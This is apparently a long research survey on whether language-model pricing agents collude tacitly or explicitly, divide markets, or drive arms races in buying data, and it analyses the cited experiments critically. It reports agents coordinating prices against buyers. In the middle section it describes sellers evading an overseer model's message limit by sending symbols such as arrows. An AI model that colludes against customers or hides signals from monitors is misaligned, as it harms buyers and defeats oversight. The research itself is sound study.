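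Comparing the first two rows gives the most convincing result. The agents used the same model and saw the same kind of data, but only those that valued future profit kept prices high, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. Under the demand formula, two sellers that charge 1.80 gain about 91% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues averaged 85% in their main setting, but took thousands of times longer.

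### Why unequal sellers charged less

A short-sighted agent planned to charge slightly less than its patient rival. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent settled at 1.65 and the short-sighted one at 1.60. They argue that a patient seller has less reason to keep its price high if its rival doesn't care about future retaliation.

But the remaining 10% increase may not be collusion. If the short-sighted seller always chooses the most profitable reply to its rival's price, then under the demand formula the patient seller earns the most by charging about 1.64, and the short-sighted seller's best reply is about 1.55. Their average price would be about 8% above the competitive level, even though neither seller threatens to retaliate. The patient seller benefits from charging more because its rival then charges more too.

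Unequal data had a similar effect, as the theory predicts. In the earlier example, a seller needed a discount factor of at least 0.50 to keep its price high, and this rises to 0.67 if its price cuts go unnoticed half the time. In the simulation, the agent with less data stayed at 1.60 because it couldn't tell what the other agent was doing. The better-informed agent tried 1.65, got no response and eventually settled at 1.55. The most profitable reply to a constant price of 1.60 is about 1.53, so this agent may just have been exploiting a rival that never reacted.

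The Q-learner had trained against another Q-learner before it was paired with the language model. The language model tried to hold its price at 1.59, but the Q-learner's price kept jumping, and the language model eventually cut its own to 1.51. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of program can't interpret each other's behaviour. However, 1,000 rounds is a very short time for a Q-learner. The trained programs of Calvano and colleagues also lost most of their gain when they faced new rivals, and recovered much of it after further learning.

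Pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one barely affected the final price, but the pair took more than twice as long to settle as two large models. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the large model led and the small one followed. In their example run, the large model changed its price 48 times in the first 344 rounds and the small one 83 times. The small model later stayed between 1.80 and 1.85, while the large one undercut it at 1.75. This behavior is unusual for a price leader, and the explanation relies heavily on that single run.

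### More sellers and a second model

The percentages for three, four and five sellers are misleading, because they compare every price with the competitive price for two. More sellers make competition stronger even without any change in behaviour, so the benchmark should fall. The demand formula gives these prices:

| Patient sellers | Competitive price | Price with the highest joint profit | Actual price | Above competitive price by |
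|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

Three agents charged two dollars, exactly the price that a single owner of all three products would choose. It is a round number, which may have helped them agree on it. Groups of four and five agents did much less well, but still charged considerably more than competitive sellers would. The agents' explanations became more defensive as the number of sellers grew. With five, some wrote about matching any fall in prices and others about preventing a race to the bottom.

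Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, using five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31, or 57% above the competitive level. The price fell to 2.00 when one agent was short-sighted and to 2.09 when one had less data. Keppo and colleagues see this as support for their main results, in which differences between the sellers also lowered the price.

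However, at 2.31, so many buyers stay away that the two sellers gain only about 14% of the extra profit available from collusion. Either seller could more than double its own profit by cutting its price to about 1.76. At 2.00 and 2.09, they would gain roughly 96% and 83% of the extra profit. With this model, the unequal sellers therefore probably earned more than the equal ones. The short-sighted pair made the opposite mistake by charging 1.05, barely above cost, when each seller could have earned more immediately by raising its price. A high price from GPT-5-mini could therefore result from collusion or poor calculation.

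Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish why their agents charge what they do. The agents' written explanations often mention price wars, but they may not reflect how the model arrives at a price. The agents may work out a strategy or repeat one from their training data. Repetition is a particular concern because the market's costs and demand come from a well-known 2020 paper. Keppo and colleagues changed these numbers when they tested whether the DeepSeek model could solve pricing problems at all, so that it couldn't rely on memory, but they kept them in the main experiments. They also don't report forcing an agent to cut its price and measuring the retaliation, as Calvano and colleagues did. They argue that high prices harm buyers whatever the cause, but the cause affects how long those prices are likely to last.

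### Agents that restore a high price and then undercut it

Collusion should be harder when the products are identical, because the cheapest seller then gets every customer. Bichler and colleagues tested language model agents in such a market, mostly with Gemini 3 Flash. The product costs 0.10 to supply, and buyers will pay up to 0.36. They compared two ways of using the model:

- A "point-price" agent sets one price every period after reading the raw record of past results, including its rival's prices.
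- A "distribution" agent assigns probabilities to 21 possible prices after reading a summary of its own past results. The program then draws prices at random with these probabilities for the next 25 or 50 periods.

Two point-price agents kept prices so high that buyers received 15% of the total gains from trade. When both sellers used distribution agents, prices fell almost to cost and buyers received 95%. The first result is based on five runs of 300 periods, and the second on ten runs of 2,000 periods for each updating interval.

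Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature of the point-price agent at a time, using five runs per version in the market with similar products. Prices stayed near the joint-profit level when the agent had to give probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the gap between prices and the competitive level, and so did replacing the raw record with a summary. The information the agents saw therefore affected prices more than the form of their answers did, which supports the finding of Keppo and colleagues on unequal data.

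The same information can lead to different results when sellers use different designs. In one test, a point-price agent faced a distribution agent that updated every period and could see its rival's prices. After about 45 periods, both had moved to the top of the price range. In the final 100 periods, the point-price agent always charged 0.36. The distribution agent matched that price two thirds of the time and undercut it by one step the rest of the time, winning all the buyers in the periods when it undercut. The distribution agent earned 66% of the profit, and the point-price agent never retaliated.

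When Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's prices from the distribution agent, the two agents' prices moved in a cycle. The point-price agent raised its price to a high level, and the distribution agent followed but stayed slightly below it. The point-price agent then briefly undercut the distribution agent to win back customers before returning to the high price. Bichler and colleagues call this "anchor-and-harvest". Prices averaged 0.26, and the distribution agent again made most of the profit (71%).

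Each of these mixed markets is a single run of 300 periods, so the profit shares could easily differ in another run. The same applies to the tests with more sellers. Three point-price agents ended with an average price of 0.26, while four held the price at 0.36. When three sellers included both designs, prices ended near cost. The run with four sellers shows that a larger group can keep prices at the maximum, but not how often this happens.

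The high prices were also easy to find because the most that buyers would pay was the top of the price range, so an agent could find the best price for a cartel without learning anything about demand. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "collusion" and don't claim that the patterns are equilibria. In the first mixed run, the point-price agent could have won more sales by charging slightly less, at least until its rival reacted. A seller that tolerates repeated undercutting doesn't fit the usual theory, in which the threat of retaliation keeps prices high.

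Some conventional pricing programs could exploit the point-price agent more thoroughly by undercutting it. In a single run, the language model faced coin betting, a learning method that uses the rival's price to work out what every alternative price would have earned. The language model tried to keep its price high for about 200 periods, while coin betting stayed one or two steps below. The language model then gave up, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Coin betting took 71% of the profit over the whole run.

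### Missing the competitive price without colluding

A price above the competitive level suggests collusion only if agents would reach the competitive level without colluding. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do by repeating an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. The experiment uses a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both post offers.

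The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers of an unspecified good. Each knew only its own limit, the most it could pay or the least it could accept, and these limits ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. If the market worked perfectly, six units would change hands in each round at $2.00. Smith's human traders came close to this within five rounds. Struski and colleagues ran the experiment ten times with each of three models, with these results in the fifth round:

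| Traders | Average price | Trades | Spread of prices around $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | $2.03 | 6 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 6.2 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 3.5 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 4.1 | 28.1% |

GPT-5.4 mini was the only model whose prices moved fairly steadily towards the competitive level. GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved on the best offer by one cent at a time and waited until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed. Many rounds reached the 300-turn limit before the agents had made all the profitable trades. A longer limit might have produced more trades, but people didn't need as much time.

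The opening offer also had a large influence. For example, when a GPT-5.4 buyer made the first offer, sellers almost always began by asking the lowest price they could accept, which left them no profit. The sellers were bargaining badly rather than colluding against the buyers.

This weakens the case for collusion in any experiment that measures it only by high prices. The objection applies less to the pricing game of Keppo and colleagues, because the short-sighted DeepSeek agents reached the competitive price. But the short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents missed it by 29%, so researchers need to test each model for ordinary mistakes before interpreting its high prices.

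### What happens when sellers can talk

Explicit collusion should be easier for language models than for earlier pricing programs, because they can discuss prices in plain language. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared five sellers who had a private message channel with five who had none. The good cost sellers $80 and was worth $100 to each of five buyers. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The main comparison used GPT-4.1 for the agents and ran ten sessions of each version.

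Agrawal and colleagues instructed sellers to secure "maximum profitability" for their company while balancing high margins against the need to complete trades. The team also asked each seller to plan and write a message to the other sellers in every round, or send none. The prompt didn't suggest fixing prices, but the team expected capable models to take the message channel as a hint to do so.

In some sessions, the prompt also included a message from the company's chief executive, saying that management was tracking the average price of the agent's completed trades and that the agent would be "decommissioned" if it failed to maintain healthy margins. Other sessions had an overseer, a separate model that read the messages and scored them for collusion. Sellers were told that they could lose their licence. If the overseer gave the highest score, it limited all further messages to five characters.

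The averages were:

| Conditions | Trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, pressure and overseer | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column gives a rough estimate of the number of trades, calculated by dividing total profit by the average profit per trade. Sellers with a message channel asked for higher prices, and the estimate suggests they didn't earn more because buyers refused many of their offers. But the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for profit without messages, $385 to $919, includes nearly all of the interval for profit with messages.

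There is better evidence that the sellers tried to collude. When they could message each other, their asking prices stayed above $90 on average and became more similar over time. Their private reasoning also showed more signs of coordination, according to ratings by a second model, GPT-4.1-mini. Some sellers told the others what to charge. After the overseer restricted their messages, they sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow, that could still signal a price change. In an earlier simulation by Wu and colleagues, cited by Agrawal and colleagues, sellers also charged more when they could communicate.

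The choice of $90 as the competitive price is questionable. At any price between $80 and $100, all five sellers want to sell and all five buyers want to buy, so supply equals demand across that range. The midpoint splits the gains fairly, but a trade at $92 could simply mean that the sellers bargained better. Agrawal and colleagues also treat one-cent cuts in asking prices as a possible signal between sellers. Struski and colleagues observed the same small steps among agents that couldn't send messages, and buyers made them too.

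The pressure from the chief executive had a much clearer effect on prices, but this doesn't show that the agents prefer collusion. The message rewarded a high price per completed trade, not total profit, so an agent could satisfy it by selling very little, which is roughly what happened. The result is still worrying, because a careless manager could easily write such an instruction, and the threat of losing a licence didn't counteract it.

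Average prices also varied with the model the sellers used. When all the sellers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they compromised more readily, and trades averaged $88.63, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1 and $89.37 for a mixed group. The confidence intervals overlap here too, and newer models may behave differently.

### Prompts, few sellers and simple demand

The wording of prompts has a large effect on the prices agents charge. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the agents' average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. But none of the pricing prompts in the main experiments included an instruction to collude. The researchers asked for long-run profit, as most businesses would. The agents' sensitivity to prompts therefore doesn't make the high prices artificial, but it does make it hard to predict what a real seller's agent would charge.

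The small number of sellers is a more serious limitation. The strongest results come from markets with two or three sellers, and prices were lower with four and five in the only experiment that ran each market size more than once. All the experiments also fixed the number of sellers in advance. In a real market, high prices would attract new sellers, and entry weakened collusion among the Q-learners in earlier work by Calvano and colleagues.

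Bichler and colleagues found high prices even when the cheapest seller won every buyer, so the result doesn't depend on one particular demand formula. However, the buyers in all the pricing games are formulas that can't bargain, search for new sellers or remember who overcharged them. In the double auction of Agrawal and colleagues, where the buyers were also agents, sellers that asked for higher prices often failed to sell.

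None of these experiments involved selling data. The products were unnamed or, in one case, heavy metals. In the market that Fish and Keppo used, supplying one more unit costs about two thirds of the competitive price. A data seller can make another copy for almost nothing, so it gains more from each extra sale and has a stronger reason to undercut its rivals. Customers in the experiments also couldn't resell what they bought, though buyers of data often can, and no product became more useful when combined with another.

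The cost of running the pricing agent could also affect whether sellers collude. A seller that charges one cent for a page can't afford to consult a large language model before every sale. Bichler and colleagues designed their distribution agent partly for this reason, since it makes one decision for 25 or 50 periods. Two such agents priced close to cost, but they couldn't see each other's prices. Sellers that use x402 can check a rival's price almost for free. No one has yet run an experiment that combines cheap, infrequent pricing decisions with fully visible prices in a market for data.

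## How can specialisation be told apart from dividing up the market?

Two sellers can avoid competition by each selling a different product, instead of keeping the price of one product high. If one sells only shipping data and the other only banking data, their sales look the same whether each is covering the topic it knows best or they are dividing the market. To tell the difference, we need to know how much data each seller would sell on the other's topic if it considered only its own immediate profit.

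### Two sellers and two topics

Suppose A and B can both sell data on shipping and on banks. A's cost per unit of shipping data is 40, and B's is 50. The costs are reversed for bank data. Each seller chooses how much of each type to sell, and the price of each type is 100 minus the total amount sold. Economists call this Cournot competition.

If A sells *x* units of shipping data and B sells *y*, A's profit is *x*(60 − *x* − *y*), which is largest when *x* = (60 − *y*)/2. B's profit is largest when *y* = (50 − *x*)/2. Both conditions hold when A sells 23.3 and B sells 13.3, at a price of 63.3. This is the competitive benchmark, and it already includes some specialisation, because each seller makes 64% of its sales in the topic it can supply more cheaply.

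If B withdraws from shipping, A sells 30 units at a price of 70. B's higher cost doesn't justify withdrawing, because B could sell 10 units while A sells 30, which would lower the price to 60 and earn B a profit of 100. Cost alone would keep B out only if each unit cost it at least 70, the price A charges on its own.

Withdrawing is profitable if both sellers do it. Each earns 722 per round when they compete in both topics and 900 when each has a topic to itself. A seller that breaks the truce earns 1,000 for one round, then 722 per round if competition returns for good. By the formula for price collusion, the truce can last if the discount factor is at least (1,000 − 900)/(1,000 − 722), or 0.36, so even fairly impatient sellers could keep to it.

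### What GPT-4o agents did

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) put pairs of language model agents in this market. The costs were the same as in the example, but the demand formula doubled every quantity without changing the prices. The main results come from GPT-4o, which is several generations old. In each 50-round run, an agent saw prices and its own sales, market shares and profits from up to 30 past rounds, and wrote notes to itself. It couldn't send messages and had no information about how many competitors it faced.

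Lin and colleagues measured specialisation with the coefficient of variation. For two products, this is the difference between a seller's two quantities divided by their sum, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 for complete withdrawal from one product. The benchmark is 0.27, and the sellers specialised more than this in all ten runs. In eight, they settled at roughly 80 units of the cheaper product and 5 of the other, which gives about 0.88.

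The table halves these quantities to match the example. The price and profit in the last row follow from the demand formula.

| | Sales in cheaper topic | Sales in other topic | Price | Each seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 23.3 | 13.3 | 63.3 | 722 |
| Both withdraw and maximise profit | 30 | 0 | 70 | 900 |
| Typical GPT-4o run | 40 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 719 |

The agents divided the market almost completely, but buyers paid less than they would have under competition and the sellers gained nothing. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents often produced too much to be able to exploit their position, but still call the result collusion, which seems too strong for these eight runs.

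B's near-absence from shipping can also be explained largely without collusion, because if A sells 40 units there, B's most profitable reply is to sell 5 rather than 13.3. A's behaviour is harder to explain, since it would have earned more by selling about 29. The prompt may have contributed by describing the task as allocating production between two products and limiting total output. This might lead an agent to concentrate on the cheaper product, even though the limit was well above what competing sellers would produce.

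Other runs look more suspicious. In one, a seller that had taken over a product cut its output to the level that maximises a monopolist's profit. In another, both sellers had costs of 50 for both products and shared each product fairly evenly, but their total output approached the monopoly level. That run looks more like collusion than many of the runs in which the sellers clearly divided the products between them.

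### Newer models and a single product

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs 15 times each. When there were no rules against collusion, they rated half of the 90 runs "severe" and another 21% "strong". Mixed pairs specialised about as much as same-model pairs. In the pricing experiments of Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, some differences between sellers lowered prices.

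The ratings depend only on how specialised the sellers are and how concentrated each product's sales are, not on prices or retaliation. With costs of 40 and 50, a run counts as severe if even one seller makes more than about 84% of its sales in one product, compared with 64% in the benchmark.

The profits are hard to reconcile with successful collusion. The two sellers earned a total of 79,829 in an average run, and competing sellers with these costs would earn 2,889 a round. The agents did better than competitors only if a run had fewer than 28 rounds. Over 50 rounds, the length that Lin and colleagues used, they would have made 55% of the competitive profit. The replication is good evidence that newer models also specialise heavily, but not that specialising increases their profits.

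In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) tested GPT-4 agents in a market with only one product, so sellers couldn't specialise in different ones. Firms of different sizes chose their output and how much to invest in lowering their costs. Mid-sized and large firms produced less than the benchmark, and prices sometimes reached twice the competitive level. Small firms produced close to their benchmark or above it. A self-interested seller should behave like these small firms when its rivals restrict output, because the higher price makes extra sales more profitable. A seller that stays out of a topic where its rival is restricting output is therefore giving up money, which needs an explanation.

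### Changing the market to see who responds

It is easier to tell which explanation is right when something in the market changes. Suppose again that A sells 30 units of shipping data and B sells none, so A has the shipping market to itself, and B has the bank market to itself. In one case, each seller's cost for the other's topic is 75, so B has no reason to enter the shipping market. In the other case, that cost is 50 for each seller, and B stays out because it fears retaliation.

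| What changes | If cost keeps B out | If fear of retaliation keeps B out |
|---|---|---|
| B's cost falls by 10 | B enters and sells 3.3 | B stays out |
| Demand rises, so the price is 130 minus sales | B enters and sells 6.7 | B stays out |
| A newcomer with B's costs arrives | It stays out | It enters and sells 13.3 |
| Researchers make B sell 10 units for one round | A may cut its shipping sales to 25 but leaves banks alone | A starts selling bank data |

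The last row describes the most direct test. B's incursion changes nothing in the market for bank data, so it gives a seller that responds only to costs and prices no reason to enter that market. If A suddenly enters it, A is probably retaliating.

All these tests require knowing the sellers' costs, and with data the cost of covering a topic matters more than the cost of a copy. If copies are free and both sellers cover shipping, each sells 33.3 at a price of 33.3 and earns 1,111 per round before the cost of collecting the data. A single seller would sell 50 at a price of 50 and earn 2,500. If covering shipping costs between 1,111 and 2,500 per round, the topic can support one seller but not two. The second seller then stays out even though its copies cost no more than the first seller's.

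Cost differences can also result from specialisation. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues had two agents set prices for two products. Each agent could pay $10,000 to cut the cost of one product from $100 to $80, and another $10,000 to cut it to $50. In seven of ten runs, one agent pulled so far ahead that it took over both products. In two, each agent invested in a different product and dominated it, and in one, both charged the same high prices. The agents started with equal costs, but by the end of a run the difference could be large enough to justify staying out of a product's market. The prompt also advised an agent that couldn't match its competitor's price on one product to consider focusing on the other.

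### Responses that are easy to misread

A rise in demand can also break up a truce, because it makes cheating more tempting. So B's entry after such a rise doesn't prove that its costs had kept it out. In a simulation, researchers can instead make the agents ignore future profits, so that retaliation no longer deters them but their costs stay the same.

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) combines this check with tests for punishment. In two simulated markets with low demand, the tests pointed to tacit collusion, but prices stayed above the competitive level even when the agents were short-sighted. Part of the increase therefore came from limits in the power network, which gave some suppliers market power. In a market with medium demand and large cost differences, prices were also high, but the tests found no punishment, so market power was the more likely cause.

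A new seller also changes the competitive benchmark. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* therefore recalculates the benchmark when it adds a third seller that sets random prices around 1.47, the benchmark for two sellers.

New agents may also be bad at pricing. In a pilot experiment for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), researchers took three markets in which two GPT-6-Luna agents were colluding and continued each for ten periods, with and without replacing sellers with new agents. Prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 periods with the original sellers, in 9 of 30 with one seller replaced, and in 1 of 30 with both replaced. Replacing the sellers ended the collusion but did not make the market competitive. The new agents opened near the highest price they had been shown, which was above even the monopoly price.

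A newcomer may win few customers because of buyers' habits. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated ten users who asked language models factual questions and came to prefer the ones that answered correctly. The models had no strategy for winning users, but in one market Qwen3 received 52% of the questions. When DeepSeek V3.2 joined that market, it received 12% and had little effect on the other models. When Qwen3 joined a less concentrated market, it received 36%. Kim and colleagues suggest that concentration makes entry harder, but Qwen3 was also far more accurate than DeepSeek, which could explain much of the difference.

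### Forcing a seller to cheat

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) presents a test for retaliation by language model agents. Tran and Yu copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes, and make one agent cheat for a single period in the copy. Both versions use the same random draws, so a difference in the rival's later behaviour is mostly due to the cheating. To count as retaliation, the rival's response must be more aggressive than that of a seller maximising its current profit, and the cheating must be unprofitable.

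Testing how sellers respond to a price cut can reveal differences that their usual prices don't show. Tran and Yu trained small Qwen3 models against an opponent that either copied the model's last price or repeatedly undercut it, then paired each model with a copy of itself. Under both kinds of training, the pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In pairs trained against the copying opponent, neither seller responded when the other cut its price by 10%, so cutting was profitable. Sellers trained against the undercutting opponent matched the cut in full and made it unprofitable, but in only four of nine training runs.

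Among nine language model agents that set prices without such training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It lowered its price by as much as its rival had, while a seller maximising its current profit would have matched only 37% of the cut. But only two of its eight sessions reached prices typical of a cartel. So with language models, retaliation and high prices can each occur without the other.

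Tran and Yu also multiplied all amounts of money by ten. This shouldn't change where prices are relative to the competitive and monopoly levels, but for six of seven agents it did. These agents were probably anchoring on particular numbers. Lin and colleagues' agents may have done something similar, since they settled on 80 and 5 units and rarely tried anything else.

Keppo and colleagues argue that measuring outcomes is the only feasible approach for now, and point out that competition authorities also judge executives by what they do, not how they think. But a forced deviation test also measures only conduct. Its main limitation is that it needs a replica of the market, and researchers can't copy a real one. They could compare similar markets instead, but the results would be less precise. A single period of cheating may also fail to provoke a seller that retaliates only against large or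 lasting incursions. Tran and Yu tested prices and trading in a financial asset, so the market division experiments still need a test of this kind.

### A simulated market for data

The experiment closest to a real data market had many more sellers. Sashihara, Fujita and colleagues, from the University of Tokyo and Toyota, describe it in *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025). It began with ten buyers and five sellers, each with one dataset, and ran for 40 steps. The datasets covered ten fields, such as finance, healthcare and sports. Each was only a description with a price, a list of columns and an update frequency, so buyers could never inspect the data itself.

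In each step, a seller could update its data, change its price, offer a new dataset, do nothing or leave. A buyer had a budget and a goal, such as predicting basketball results, and could plan, search, buy, analyse, wait or leave. More buyers and sellers joined as trade increased.

By the end, 1,149 buyers and 1,144 sellers had taken part and made 3,014 transactions. Only 365 sellers, or 32%, ever sold anything. Datasets that sold at least once averaged 7.5 sales, but the most popular one, on urban air quality, had 192. Demand was spread fairly evenly across fields at first, then concentrated on cybersecurity and social media after step 25. Later, cybersecurity declined while social media kept growing and environmental science picked up. Most sellers became passive, and "do nothing" made up more than 60% of sellers' actions by step 15 and nearly 80% by step 40.

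### Comparison with Ocean Protocol

Sashihara and colleagues compared their market with 6,826 transactions from May 2022 to June 2025 on Ocean Protocol, a system for selling access to data through blockchain tokens. The transaction records identify buyers by wallet address, which doesn't reveal whether a person or a program made the purchase.

The comparison relies partly on power laws, in which the number of datasets with *k* sales is proportional to *k*<sup>−*a*</sup>. If the exponent *a* is 2.58, datasets with twice as many sales are about six times rarer. A smaller exponent means very popular datasets are more common.

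| | Simulation | Ocean Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for sales per dataset | 2.58 | 2.30 |
| Exponent for trading partners per participant | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Exponent for purchases per buyer | 11.84 | 1.06 |
| Most purchases by one buyer | 10 | More than 500 |
| Correlation of trading volume between steps | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The simulation reproduced the concentration of sales on a few datasets and the network of buyers and sellers fairly well, but not the behaviour of individual buyers. Simulated buyers typically made about three purchases, while Ocean Protocol had some extremely active customers. Each simulated buyer had forty steps with one action per step, and also had to use those steps for planning, searching and analysing, so it could not make hundreds of purchases.

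Repeat purchases were also much too rare. Only 14 of 2,998 buyer-dataset pairs involved more than one purchase. This is a serious gap for studying collusion or stable niches, because both depend on sellers meeting the same rivals and customers again. Trading volume was also too steady, probably because busy periods attracted newcomers who made their own purchases a few steps later.

### Why concentrated sales aren't niches

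Sales are concentrated when a few sellers make most of them, whether or not sellers avoid each other's topics. If 100 sellers all offer air-quality data and one wins nearly every buyer, sales are highly concentrated but the sellers haven't split into niches. Separate niches would require successful sellers in different fields and little overlap between their offers, which the researchers didn't measure. The simulation also assigned each new dataset to a field, so sellers didn't choose their initial topics.

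The instructions influenced the main results. New buyers had a 50% chance of receiving a goal based on a list of best-selling datasets, which made popular topics more popular and helped create the trends in demand. In the IBM models, by contrast, buyers' interests stayed the same while sellers moved between topics in search of profit.

The prompt instructed sellers to do nothing unless they had a particular reason to act, because updating and creating data costs money in real markets. The simulation also removed sellers whose data went unsold for ten steps. The setup therefore produced some of the inactivity, and sellers that arrived late had little time to sell anything.

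The same instruction discouraged price changes. Prices among passive sellers can look as steady as they would under tacit collusion, even though no seller expects retaliation. Rerunning the simulation without that instruction, and making one seller undercut the others on a popular dataset, would show whether its rivals had been choosing not to compete or following the instruction.

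## When does buying data become an arms race?

Agents that buy data may also be rivals, but their spending becomes an arms race only if each one's gain depends on being ahead of the others, as it did for the two trading agents that kept buying faster feeds.

### A purchase that neither agent can afford to skip

Suppose two trading agents, A and B, can each buy a dataset for $3. If only one owns it, the owner takes $10 from the other. If both own it, neither has an advantage.

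| | B buys | B doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| A buys | A loses $3, B loses $3 | A gains $7, B loses $10 |
| A doesn't buy | A loses $10, B gains $7 | Both stay at zero |

Buying is A's best choice whatever B does. If B doesn't buy, A gains $7 instead of nothing, and if B does, A loses $3 instead of $10. The same is true for B, so both buy and each loses $3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

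If the agents face the same choice every day, they might escape the arms race the way colluding sellers keep prices high. An agent that buys the data while the other holds off gains $7 once, then loses $3 a day if the race resumes for good. By the formula for price collusion, both agents can keep holding off if the discount factor is at least 7/(7 + 3), or 0.7. But each agent has to find out whether the other has bought the data, which is harder than checking a posted price.

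The agents would still buy at any price below $10, so a seller with no competitors could charge each of them almost $10 and collect almost $20 for a dataset that leaves both agents worse off. The payments only transfer money to the seller, but the work of collecting and processing the data is wasted, and high prices encourage sellers to produce more data of this kind.

### How total spending grows with the number of rivals

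In most races, agents choose how much to spend, not just whether to buy. Economists often describe such races with a contest model, which Gordon Tullock made popular. In its simplest form, *n* buyers compete for a prize worth *V*, and each buyer's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A buyer that spends *x* while the others spend *y* in total expects to earn

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

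This is largest when *V* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1, the point at which one more dollar of spending raises the expected prize by exactly one dollar. If all the buyers are alike, *y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². For a prize of $100:

| Buyers | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25.00 | $50 | $25.00 |
| 4 | $18.75 | $75 | $6.25 |
| 10 | $9.00 | $90 | $1.00 |

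As the number of rivals grows, each buyer spends less, but together they spend a larger share of the prize's value. Two buyers that each cut their spending from $25 to $10 would still have equal chances of winning, and each would expect to keep $40. But either could then raise its spending to $20, win two thirds of the time and expect to keep about $47.

Buyers also spend more when a small lead does more to improve their chance of winning. If that chance depended on the square of each buyer's spending, two buyers would spend $50 each and neither would profit on average. Races for fast-moving data may be closer to this case, because an agent that sees a price change slightly late may make no profit.

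### Data that is useful even when everyone has it

Some data benefits each buyer regardless of what the others own. Suppose two food delivery agents can each buy traffic data for $3, and each saves $5 in fuel and spoiled meals by using it. Each gains $2 by buying the data, whether or not the other buys it too.

Many datasets do both. If the traffic data also let a sole owner take $10 worth of customers from the other, each agent would have a strong reason to buy it, but both would still be $2 better off if both bought it. If the savings were only $1, each would lose $2. To tell whether a race is wasteful, we need to compare the outcome when everyone has the data with the outcome when nobody does.

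The buyers' profits alone don't show whether buying data has become an arms race, because customers may receive the benefit. For example, suppose two delivery agents each pay $3 for data that saves them $5. If competition forces both to pass the savings on to customers, each agent loses $3, but customers gain $10, which is more than the $6 the agents spent.

### Why a seller may want only one buyer

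Although data is easy to copy, a seller can earn more by selling it to fewer buyers if each additional buyer makes the data less valuable to the others. The table compares three datasets a seller could offer two agents. Profits are before paying for the data, and are zero if neither agent owns it.

| What the data does | Sole owner's profit | Profit of each of two owners | Profit of an agent whose rival alone owns it | Two ordinary copies sell for | One exclusive copy sells for |
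|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes money from the rival | $10 | $0 | −$10 | $20 | $20 |
| Finds bargains that only one agent can take | $10 | $2 | $0 | $4 | $10 |
| Cuts the buyer's own costs | $4 | $4 | $0 | $8 | $4 |

An agent will pay up to the difference between its profit when it owns the data and its profit when only its rival does. In the first row, this is $10 for an ordinary copy and $20 for the exclusive one, because the exclusive owner gains $10 and avoids losing $10. If the agents bid against each other for the exclusive copy, the winner pays about $20 and both end up $10 poorer. An exclusive sale therefore leaves only one owner but doesn't end the arms race, because the agents still compete through their bids.

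The seller prefers an exclusive sale when the two agents' combined profit is higher with one owner than with two, as in the second row. An exclusive sale can then avoid some duplicated work, since only one agent processes the data. In the third row, an exclusive sale would keep the data from an agent that could have used it to save $4.

Exclusivity is hard to promise when a copy costs almost nothing to make. In the second row, a seller that has already received $10 could offer the other agent a second copy for $2. A buyer that expects this will pay only $2 for the "exclusive" copy, so the seller needs a contract with a penalty large enough to make its promise credible.

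In 1986, the economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer showed that someone selling information to competing traders may earn more by adding errors to it, and can earn still more by giving each buyer a version with different errors. When informed traders buy or sell, they move the market price and reveal part of what they know, which makes the information less valuable. A data seller might therefore limit the accuracy of its product instead of the number of buyers.

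### The race for speed in financial markets

The best measurements of a race to use information come from high-frequency trading, in which firms use computers to trade within tiny fractions of a second. Many of these firms act as market makers. A market maker posts offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread.

When public news changes what the share is worth, the posted prices become stale. The market maker tries to cancel them, while other firms try to trade at the old prices first. For example, if the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index rises in Chicago, firms race to buy related funds elsewhere before the funds' prices catch up. This is called latency arbitrage, or sniping.

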